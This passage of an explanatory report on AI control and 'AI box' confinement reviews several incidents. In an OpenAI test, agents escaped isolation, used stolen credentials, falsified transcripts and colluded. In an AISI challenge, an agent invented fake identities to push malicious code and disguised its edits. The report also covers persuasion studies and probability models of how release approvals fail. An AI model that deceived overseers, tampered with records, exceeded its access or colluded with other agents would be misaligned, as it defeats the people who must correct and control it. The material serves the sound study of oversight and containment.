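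They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. Wijk and colleagues call the agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

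The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a misleadingly innocent description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, since the agent had obtained approval from the board. The second reader accepted the same worthless kind of authorisation as the agent that obeyed "GO".

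GPT-5.6 Sol, which was helping the investigators examine the evidence, was also one of the two models in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They thought that reading about so much cooperation between agents might make it more inclined to protect the other agents.

Despite these problems, delegating the reading was probably the right choice. Three people could not have read all the transcripts, and the AI readers found passages that people could then check. The main findings also do not depend on a single summary, since the investigators could trace messages on the board back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

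### Can a log serve as evidence?

Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so a log is not conclusive evidence of what an agent did if the agent could influence what it recorded. The alterations that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. More skilful alterations would be harder to find, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring. It says none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with what the investigators found, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The investigators did not address the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out.

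To estimate how complete their transcripts were, the investigators chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This method works best if the agents can't alter the board or the transcripts, and here they might have been able to alter both. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages from the board but never saw an attempt succeed.

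The agents' reasoning was especially valuable. Agents that wanted to change the record of their actions showed no interest in changing their chains of thought, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. They also seemed to want to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found no agent that gave deceiving people as its reason for tampering. A group of agents that wanted to deceive people would presumably leave a much less helpful record.

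The independent investigation covered only part of the incident. It stopped at 13 July, before the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster, and it excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting and editing choices reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

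### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers, later wrote that the investigation had changed her understanding of the attack. Platformer reports that there were more agents and more message boards than she had known about. Some agents had volunteered to end their runs early to benefit the group, and some had falsified records of what they had done. She also learned that the agents already had a way to get the answers before they attacked Hugging Face. She and Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, had both assumed that the agents broke in to steal the answers.

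That mistake is understandable if one knows only that agents taking a test broke into a site that might hold the solutions. A log of their actions alone would probably have pointed to the same wrong motive. The investigators learned the real motive from the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another.

Cotra concluded that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. She argued that they might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

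The 50% figure is an impression, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and a way for the models to influence one another. It also found that the models' tendency to break into systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. But Cotra is worried about future agents with more ambitious goals, and testing existing agents does little to address that worry.

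Her concern is harder to rule out for the week from 13 to 19 July, because no outside investigator has published an account of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence does not exclude the possibility that agents left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and began a full rebuild of the cluster.

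### Would the new monitors have caught it?

In August, OpenAI claimed that the monitors it was using by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, after expanding these monitors into its four-layer system, the company reported results from a replay of the recorded activity. The new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach.

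This is encouraging, because 30 hours is plenty of time to stop a test. The breach happened on a Saturday, so an alert only a few hours earlier might have gone unread if OpenAI's working-hours limit on most alerts applied to evaluations like this one. But 30 hours' warning would have included all of Friday.

However, as Diario TI noted, OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no one has published an independent check. The company also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so catching the same incident is a fairly easy test. A replay of one attack also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitors would raise on an ordinary day.

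OpenAI's technical report says that agents first reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's servers first disclosed private information to them. A warning of "more than 30 hours" suggests that OpenAI measured from a later escape. If so, the agents may have had internet access and a busy message board for well over a day before the alert.

The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the warning. On 27 June, staff received a real alert, discovered the message board and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August might have changed that decision, but only if someone had classified the agents' notes to one another as a severe problem.

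## Is persuading one person still enough?

The gatekeeper of 2002 had one large decision to make, whether to let the AI out completely, and he made it alone. An AI company makes many smaller decisions about what its models may do, and the number of people an AI would have to persuade varies by decision. The OpenAI staff who let the June run continue, for example, did so without any agent having to persuade them.

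### Who can release an AI?

A company's leaders normally decide whether to release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's confirmation on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that, in internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said it fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

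Jain's explanation leaves it unclear who made the decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, gave the final say on releasing a model to the chief executive or someone he chose. An internal safety group advised him, and the board could overrule him. Under these rules one person could approve publication, but he could hardly do it secretly, since many people help to launch a product and any of them could object. A company can also withdraw a product, but if it posts a model's files for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

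Someone could also steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its new security measures, along with limits on how fast data can leave its systems. A large model's weights take up so much space that these limits give security staff time to notice someone copying them.

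Requiring two people to approve every use of the weights stops an employee who has fallen under an AI's influence from copying them alone. If they only have to approve his access, he can act alone once he has it, and so can everyone else with the same access.

An employee may not need anyone else's consent to widen an agent's permissions, for example by connecting it to her email or letting it run commands without asking her each time. Withdrawing the permission the next day won't undo any emails the agent has already sent.

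Accepting an AI's code is also a release, because the code may run on thousands of machines that the AI could not reach by itself. In many companies, a colleague reviews each change before it goes in. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose changes, but people called maintainers decide which ones to accept, and a small project may have only one maintainer. Maintainers can remove bad code when they notice it, but other people may have installed it by then.

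### Everyone must agree, or anyone can act

Suppose three people must all approve a release, and an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each of them. If they decide independently, it has a 12.5% chance of persuading all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In general, if *k* people must all agree and each independently gives in with probability *p*, the chance of release is *p*ᵏ.

Real reviewers are rarely so independent. They may share an employer and training, and may all read the same document. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI finds an argument that works on everybody, and that otherwise the three decide independently as before. The chance of release is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%.

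Part of that increase comes from each reviewer now being easier to persuade, with a 60% chance of giving in instead of 50%. But even if we make the reviewers more resistant to ordinary arguments, so that each is back at 50% overall, all three still give in about 24% of the time, nearly twice as often as three independent reviewers.

| People who must all agree | Chance of release if they decide independently | Chance of release if one argument has a 20% chance of working on everyone |
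|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 3% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.1% |

If reviewers share a weakness of this kind, adding more of them cannot bring the chance below 20%. A company with five reviewers would gain more from replacing one with someone who thinks differently than from hiring five more like them.

Suppose any one of *n* people can release the AI alone, and each independently gives in with probability *p*. The AI fails only if they all refuse, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with each additional person. If there are 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

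The rule for deciding therefore matters more than the number of people. The following figures are for the same three people, each with a 10% chance of giving in. The last column adds a reader outside the conversation who can veto the release and has the same 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of release | With an independent reader who has a veto |
|---|---|---|
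| One named person decides | 10% | 1% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Any one of the three can act | 27% | 2.7% |

A log by itself doesn't change any of these probabilities, except perhaps by making people more careful. It helps after a release if someone can still reverse it. A colleague who reads the log can revoke an agent's access, but can't take back weights that an employee has copied to a stranger's computer.

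The independent reader does more, but only if the company makes everyone wait for the reader's answer. That is easy to arrange when a committee decides on a launch, but harder when any of 1,000 employees can widen an agent's permissions with a click, because a veto would mean delaying every change until someone had reviewed it. A company could require the wait only for the most dangerous permissions and have reviewers check the others in the log afterwards.

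Two-person approval can also be much weaker than intended if the person seeking approval can choose whom to ask. Suppose an employee who wants to release the AI may ask any of 50 colleagues to countersign, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing. If he keeps asking, there is a 92% chance that someone will agree. If the company chooses one colleague for him, the chance is 5%. A log of refusals would help because each colleague could see how many others had already said no.

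Logs can even increase the danger, because a very persuasive argument in a transcript reaches everyone who reads it. A company that circulates the transcript among people who can each release the AI adds to *n*. It would be safer to choose readers who can block a release but cannot carry one out.

### How persuasive are AI models?

The value of *p* for a real gatekeeper is unknown. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments on members of the public, who had nothing to release. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for around 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking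 to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. To help them win, the researchers let them choose the policies, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

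Coaching did not close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, where they used a tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then did about one point better, which could easily be chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. Normally it answered almost instantly, with nearly 300 words at a time. When they held it to the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

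A gatekeeper could take the same precaution by limiting how much a boxed AI may write and how quickly. This would help only partly, since the slowed models still moved people by nearly 10 points. Telling the gatekeeper to watch for false claims might help even less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants who heard more of them were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

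Release requires someone to act, and people may change their opinion without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested 15 combinations of five AI models and three kinds of conversation. How much a combination changed people's attitudes did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst way to get them to act, for example by signing a petition.

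Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could change what people did. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and the AI was Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

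Both effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered the charity participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the earlier AI conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The fact that persuasion fades gives some support for a compulsory delay before an irreversible release, which one of Tuxedage's commenters proposed in 2013. But the researchers did not measure the effect after a day or a week, and most companies would not be willing to wait longer than that. The AI could also use the delay to make its case again, unless the gatekeeper stopped talking to it.

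### Does a warning help?

A gatekeeper, unlike Hackenburg's participants, knows that he is talking to an AI and that it may want something from him. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether warning people of an AI's aim changes how much it persuades them. Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a model then argued against it. On average, confidence fell by 10.9 points. It fell by 9.1 points among people told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when the conversation was presented as a debate.

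Neither difference from the ordinary conversation was large enough to rule out chance. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so a warning may help a little. But the researchers estimated at least a 97% chance that the AI kept at least half its effect despite the warning. People who called the theory very important to their view of the world also became about eight points less confident in it. The gatekeeper's main defences are being on guard and caring about the subject, and neither protected these people very well.

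The AI may have a weaker case to argue than the one in Costello and colleagues' study, which would help the gatekeeper. Their AI argued against conspiracy theories, most of which the evidence contradicts. When they told the model to persuade people without using facts or reasoning, the effect dropped to 3.8 points. An AI that wants a bad release may have fewer true facts to use, although Hackenburg's results suggest that false claims might be enough.

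We cannot estimate *p* from these results. A participant who moves from 80 to 69 on a scale still believes the theory, and a gatekeeper who is 11 points less sure that he should refuse will still refuse. The share of people who changed sides is a better comparison. In a second experiment with a newer model, 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of people who had talked about something else. Fewer might have done so if they had promised in advance to hold out and expected to lose their jobs for giving in. But the AI had only a few messages with each of them, whereas a company's employees may talk to a model all day for months.

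### Is it safer to read than to talk?

Does a person who reads the log before a release have the same *p* as the person who talked to the AI? Some experiments have compared talking to an AI with reading a single message from it. Costello and colleagues found that one message answering the participant's own reasons for believing the theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

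Experiments on political opinions support the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, so the message had around two-thirds of the conversation's effect. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which long conversations were no more persuasive than a single basic argument.

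A reader who cannot reply is therefore only a little safer than someone in the conversation, at least when the AI is writing to that reader. When someone reads a log, the AI wrote the text for somebody else. I expect this to make the text less persuasive, for the reason Yudkowsky gave when he refused to publish his transcripts. Researchers have measured how much AI changes the opinions of the people it addresses, but they don't seem to have measured this for people who read the transcript later.

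The nearest evidence concerns whether readers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In one version, called consultancy, a model that had read the story argued for an answer that might be wrong. In another, called debate, two such models defended different answers. Some of the human judges asked questions during the exchange, while others only read the finished transcript. In consultancy, the judges who only read the transcript saw the model try to persuade another model.

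In the debates, judges who only read were as accurate as judges who took part. Hearing the other side made a larger difference than taking part. Judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% without help. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled many judges.

This suggests giving the independent reader more than the log. If the log contains only the AI's case for release and the replies of someone it has convinced, the reader is judging a consultancy. A company could ask another person or model to write the strongest case against release and attach it. But the setting was much easier than a real decision, because the story contained the right answer, the models could quote from it, and software checked that the quotations were genuine. There may be no such text to check when the question is whether an AI is safe.

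Models now do much of the reading, and they can be persuaded too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that two models acting as judges became much less accurate when an adviser argued confidently for a wrong answer.

Showing a committee only a short summary, and not letting it talk to the AI, limits its exposure but may not prevent the AI from persuading it. The members can take their time and cannot get drawn into an argument, but Costello and colleagues found no sign that halving the length of the AI's replies made them less persuasive, so a summary that keeps the AI's best argument may keep most of its force. The summary may also leave out the evidence that would have warned the committee. It would probably be better to let one reader with no power to release the AI see everything and report any signs of manipulation to the committee.

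### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent offered malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to press a real maintainer into accepting it, but failed to get approval. The agent was working on a cyber-security challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven different models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents running on Claude Mythos 5, and the attempt to get the malicious code accepted was the most serious case.

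In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, Mitchell (2026) reports that after its proposal was turned down, the agent opened a second account, posed as an independent developer and endorsed the proposal. When that failed, it said the malicious part had been an accident, made superficial changes and tried again. It also began emailing people directly. AISI adds that when someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

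The invented developer was an attempt to make one opinion look like two. Some evidence suggests this can work on people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants talked to a persuasive AI agent while a second agent played a fellow listener, and they were more easily persuaded after seeing the second agent accept the argument. Reviewers who see one another's votes may influence each other in the same way, which is a reason to have them record their decisions separately before comparing them.

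Zain Javed, the technology chief of a security company, told Mitchell that businesses should require a second approver for important decisions, someone independent of the person making the request. He would treat a supporting opinion that arrives with the request as a reason to slow down. He also advised checking the request through a route the requester does not control, such as a phone number already on file. These measures help keep the reviewers' errors independent, which the formula *p*ᵏ assumes.

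The maintainer's refusal alone was enough here because the agent needed their approval. AISI had transcripts of the runs, but no monitor designed to read them while the agents worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not know about it until the morning of 28 July, so it could not help the maintainer before then. Its general security monitoring had detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the discovery.

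This refusal protected one project, but an agent that approached 1,000 projects would need only one to accept its code. If each project's maintainers had a one in 1,000 chance of accepting, the agent would succeed 63% of the time. Reading the log promptly is very useful here, because someone who sees the first attempt can stop the agent before it makes the other 999.

AISI had already made a release decision when it gave the agents open access to the internet, and no agent had to persuade anyone to get that access. The agents could contact the maintainer only because of that decision. AISI wanted to find out what the models could do, and its staff had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as the models improved.

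AISI urges caution in interpreting the case. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber-security work, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the agent think it could not solve the challenge without going outside its task. AISI also cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The maintainer's decision was real whatever the agent believed, but the case is weak evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use.

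### The engineer who was convinced

In 2022, an AI persuaded Google engineer Blake Lemoine that it was sentient, but Google reviewed his evidence and disagreed. Lemoine had been testing the chatbot, LaMDA, which Google had not yet opened to the public, for discriminatory language. That June, after Google had put him on leave, he published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google dismissed him in July, saying that he had broken its employment and data security policies.

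By the standards of the AI-box game, LaMDA, a chatbot much weaker than today's, had already won over Lemoine. But he had no power to release it to the public. Google required several people's consent to publish a model. In practice, though, any employee with a copy of the transcript could publish the conversation, and Lemoine did so without anyone's agreement.

Many outside AI researchers also read the transcript and concluded that LaMDA was imitating the way people talk about their feelings. This is only weak evidence that a reader is harder to convince than the person in the conversation, because the researchers also knew more than most people about how such models work, and Lemoine had spent far longer with this one. Google had its own reasons to reject his claim, since selling the services of a sentient system would be awkward.

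As far as anyone knows, LaMDA was not trying to achieve anything. Lemoine asked it leading questions, and it gave the kind of answers such questions tend to produce. A model trying to get released would presumably choose more carefully whom to persuade and what to ask for.

### When the whole company is under pressure

Even if a company makes its reviewers independent of the AI's arguments, they can all still face pressure from the same customers. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

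Restoring GPT-4o was a release in the sense used here, because it gave the model back its access to many people. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o put pressure on OpenAI, and none of the company's managers had to talk to the model or find it convincing. There is no sign that GPT-4o aimed for this. But if companies train models to please people, some users will become attached to them, and the effect on the company is the same whether or not a model intends it.

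Customer pressure can affect every gatekeeper at once, like an argument with a 20% chance of working on all of them. A committee of ten executives is no safer than one of five if they all fear losing the same subscriptions. Reading the logs may not help much either if users rate the worrying conversations highly, as they tended to in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude.

Companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products. Jain acknowledged to the press that safety involves a trade-off, and the company accepted it. But the public had never used the model, so nobody outside the company was attached to it or had built a business on it. The decision on GPT-4o was harder because millions of people already had that model and could all complain at once.

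## Is AI control the old box under another name?

Yudkowsky's games are the best-known part of the writing on AI boxes, but computer scientists were already studying confinement in the 1970s, and philosophers took it up after 2002. If these researchers also expected one person to talk to the AI in secret, AI control's use of logs and monitors is a break with the whole tradition. Otherwise, the secrecy came from Yudkowsky's games, and AI control may be an older idea than it seems.

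### How much should come out of the box?

The early work concerned ordinary software. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, much as people now let tax software read their bank statements. The customer worries that the program's owner will get the data. The simplest precaution is total isolation, which stops the program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information.

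A legitimate channel can leak too. The program's owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, so the program could encode some of the data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but reducing it to zero would take much more work. Data can also leak through covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much the covert channels could carry.

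The philosopher David Chalmers described the same trade-off in 2010, when he wrote about the singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. In what he called a leakproof singularity, developers would create AI inside a simulated world and watch it there before deciding whether to give it access to ours. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless, because even observing an AI lets some information out, and an AI that has no effect on people is no use to them.

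Chalmers therefore also wanted to restrict what went into the box. He thought developers should not talk to the AI or give it information about people, since an AI that understood human psychology could work out how to persuade them to release it. Today's language models fail this condition from the start because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, examines a less isolated design called an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that an oracle could set traps for people or manipulate them, or that people could become dependent on it. The paper still rates oracles as strictly safer than AIs without this restriction.

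Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would have let an oracle say far less. His *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposed a protocol for a more secure box, which he hoped might delay the harm from superintelligence while people benefited from it. Users would ask only "safe questions", which a person could answer without the AI and whose possible answers were all equally likely to be right.

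Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, one of which works. Each would take three years to test, and she has no reason to prefer either. If she picks at random, she will find the cure after three years half the time and after six years the other half, or four and a half years on average. If she instead asks an AI which to test first, an honest one would save her a year and a half on average, and a malicious one could delay her by as much. She gets the cure either way, and a one-bit answer leaves the AI very little room for persuasion.

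It is hard to find enough questions like this, because people mostly want a superintelligence to help with problems they cannot solve themselves, and the definition excludes those problems. A scientist who has received several good answers will also want to ask the AI for its reasons. A critic of the protocol expected people to relax its restrictions gradually.

### Who was supposed to watch?

Lampson did not have to consider a gatekeeper, because the program's owner already wanted the data and needed no persuading. He did not discuss staff, and his overseer was a program called the supervisor, which today would be called the core of the operating system. Nobody could confine the supervisor, so the customer had to trust it. Lampson defined trust as the belief that the supervisor would not leak the data or help another program leak it.

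The customer trusts the supervisor to behave well, whereas control researchers trust a monitor because it is weak. But one of Lampson's rules applies directly to AI agents. If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. Anthropic's monitors did not meet this standard when they failed to cover helper agents that an employee's agent had started.

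He identified a reason to keep a log, though he did not propose one. A customer who gets wrong results at least has evidence to support a claim for compensation, but if the program leaks the data, there will usually be no sign of it.

Chalmers proposed the simulated world as a way to watch the AI. Its creators would study the AI's behaviour in many environments and, if they liked it, remove the barriers gradually. They might allow limited communication first, and later connect the AI to physical machinery and give it access to its own code. Release would therefore involve a series of decisions, as it does in AI companies now. But Chalmers did not discuss keeping records, requiring several people to agree, or using other programs as monitors.

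He also doubted that watching an AI without talking to it would be safe. He thought a superintelligence that had read enough human text could behave in a way that would lead anyone observing it to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's games but did not suggest that real developers should keep their observations secret.

Yampolskiy's protocol replaced the lone gatekeeper with several overseers. A group of experts could check each question before anyone asked it, and simple programs with no power to release the AI would handle all contact with it. The same critic objected that a simple program can be fooled too. That is true, although the program has no sympathy or ambition for an AI to appeal to.

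Bostrom also suggested using several overseers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered human gatekeepers a weak point, and one of his proposals was to build several oracles with slightly different code and information. A simple mechanism would compare their answers and show people the answers only if they all agreed. He also described tripwires, which are automatic tests that shut an AI down if they detect signs of danger. In this report's terms, a tripwire is a monitor that can stop the AI.

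Later writers treated the box more like a laboratory. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the expectation that careful research teams will test a powerful AI thoroughly before using it, and discusses how to do this when the AI might be dangerous even during the tests. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for container software that would let researchers study an AI while guarding against leaks, cyberattacks and manipulation from inside.

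Of these proposals, Turchin's (2021) is the closest to present practice. He modelled the box on the layered safety systems of a nuclear power station. His summary, *Catching Treacherous Turn*, describes four layers: safe design, active monitoring, barriers against escape, and measures that work from a distance if the AI gets out. A "treacherous turn" is the point at which an AI that has been cooperating begins to act against its operators. Turchin suggested that it might be briefly visible as a plain, unencrypted "thought". AI companies now read chains of thought hoping to find something similar.

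So the secrecy seems to have come from Yudkowsky's game. Yampolskiy's experts and Bostrom's comparison of answers both depend on more than one person being able to see what the AI wrote. The amount of output to read has changed much more since then. A safe question produces one bit, while a session with a coding agent may contain hundreds of steps.

### Why Greenblatt prefers another name

Filan asked how control differed from boxing, which he remembered AI safety people discussing a lot about ten years earlier. Greenblatt replied that "in some sense, you could just rename" control to boxing, but thought boxing was a much worse name.

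To Greenblatt, the word "box" suggests only mechanisms that restrict what an AI can do. It leaves out using weaker AIs as monitors and observing the AI in a wide range of situations, which can rule out some problems without a physical barrier. It also suggests a very powerful system that is allowed to do almost nothing. Greenblatt had in mind systems closer to human ability, with fairly broad access, because they could not do much useful work without it.

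He was right about what most people picture when they hear the word, but observation was part of the academic tradition from at least 2010, and Bostrom and Yampolskiy had proposed automatic checks. The weaker AI is a more important addition. An ordinary program can count the bits in an answer or compare two answers, but it cannot tell whether a code change makes sense. A language model often can, so a company can let an agent write code and still have a model check every change.

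Broad access also changes what people are trying to prevent. Shlegeris told Filan that an AI company should be able to argue that its models' weights will never leave its servers, which is a box in the old sense. But he did not think this was enough, because a model might take control of the data centre it was running in. Greenblatt added that a model doing safety research could sabotage that research. A developer could then use the research to build a later AI loyal to the first model instead of to people.

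In both cases the AI does its damage without leaving the box. The breach of OpenAI's own research cluster in July, for example, would have been serious even if the agents had never reached the internet.

Control also offers a better way to test whether a safeguard works. A red team plays the attacker and looks for the most damaging strategy a model could follow, and the developer sees whether the safeguards stop it. Greenblatt wanted the team to find the best strategies available, as people do when they test whether a cipher is secure, rather than imagine how an evil AI might think. In the AI-box game, a human played the AI, so a win for the gatekeeper showed almost nothing about a real superintelligence.

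Red-teaming has a similar but less severe limit. If the model is a better attacker than the red team, safeguards that stop the team may still fail against the model. When the two are about equally capable, the test is informative, and people can repeat it whenever the model or the safeguards change.

| | AI box | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed ability of the AI | Often far beyond human, though Chalmers and Turchin also considered weaker systems | Roughly human, with a weaker model available as a monitor |
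| Access the AI receives | A simulated world, a text channel or as little as one bit per answer | Code, files and other tools, with some actions blocked or delayed |
| Who watches | One gatekeeper in 2002; researchers, experts or simple programs in other proposals | A trusted model, with people examining what it flags |
| What counts as failure | The AI gets out, or persuades someone to let it out | The AI causes serious harm before anyone can stop it, inside or outside the company's systems |
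| Whether anyone can test the claim | Only with much weaker stand-ins when the claim is about superintelligence | Yes, for present models, if the red team is at least as good an attacker as the model |

Control therefore includes a box, but most of what is new in it deals with an AI that already has substantial access. A company that lets an agent run code and use its internal systems has released it several times, by the broad definition of release. A supporter of strict boxing could fairly object that the company has given up the strongest protection and is trying to compensate by monitoring the agent. Control researchers would answer that companies will give their agents this access anyway, because the agents can't do their work without it.

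### Does the argument of 2002 apply to control?

Yudkowsky's claim was about a transhuman mind. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he wrote that keeping things inside their boundaries works better for boiling kettles than for such minds. An AI that did not share human values would frighten him even if it only wanted to answer questions.

Chalmers agreed about superintelligence, which he expected to escape a virtual world if it wanted to. He was more optimistic about AIs at or somewhat above human level, which he thought people might observe for an initial period without losing control. Shlegeris and Greenblatt make a similar claim about roughly human-level systems. Someone can consistently accept Yudkowsky's argument and believe that control can work for now, so an AI-box win in 2002 is not evidence against trusted monitoring in 2026.

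But "roughly human" describes any real model only loosely, because models are much better at some things than others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI models persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. A model could be a mediocre planner and still be better than any person at getting a tired reviewer to approve a request. Control researchers would have to measure the abilities that could help a model get past their particular safeguards, since its average ability could be misleading.

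Speed also gives an AI an advantage. In 1993, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that confinement was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over several years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. If a master took one minute to consider a message, a prisoner would have nearly two years to plan the next one.

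Machine monitors address part of Vinge's argument, because a monitor can run at about the same speed as the agent. A company can also make the agent wait, which is much easier with a program than with an employee. Chalmers had suggested slowing down the simulation so that worrying AIs could be left running safely while researchers worked on others. He thought switching them off might be a form of genocide if they were conscious.

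The 2002 argument therefore applies to control only once models are far more capable than the people and monitors checking them. The question is whether monitoring can keep up with models until then, and whether anyone will notice when it falls behind.

### Can weaker monitors keep up?

The definition of a trusted model creates a problem as AI improves. If developers trust a model only because it is weak, they cannot trust one above a certain level of ability. That limit stays fixed while companies improve their models, so the newest models get further and further above it. Ability is not a single number, but the argument holds for whatever abilities are needed both to scheme and to catch a schemer.

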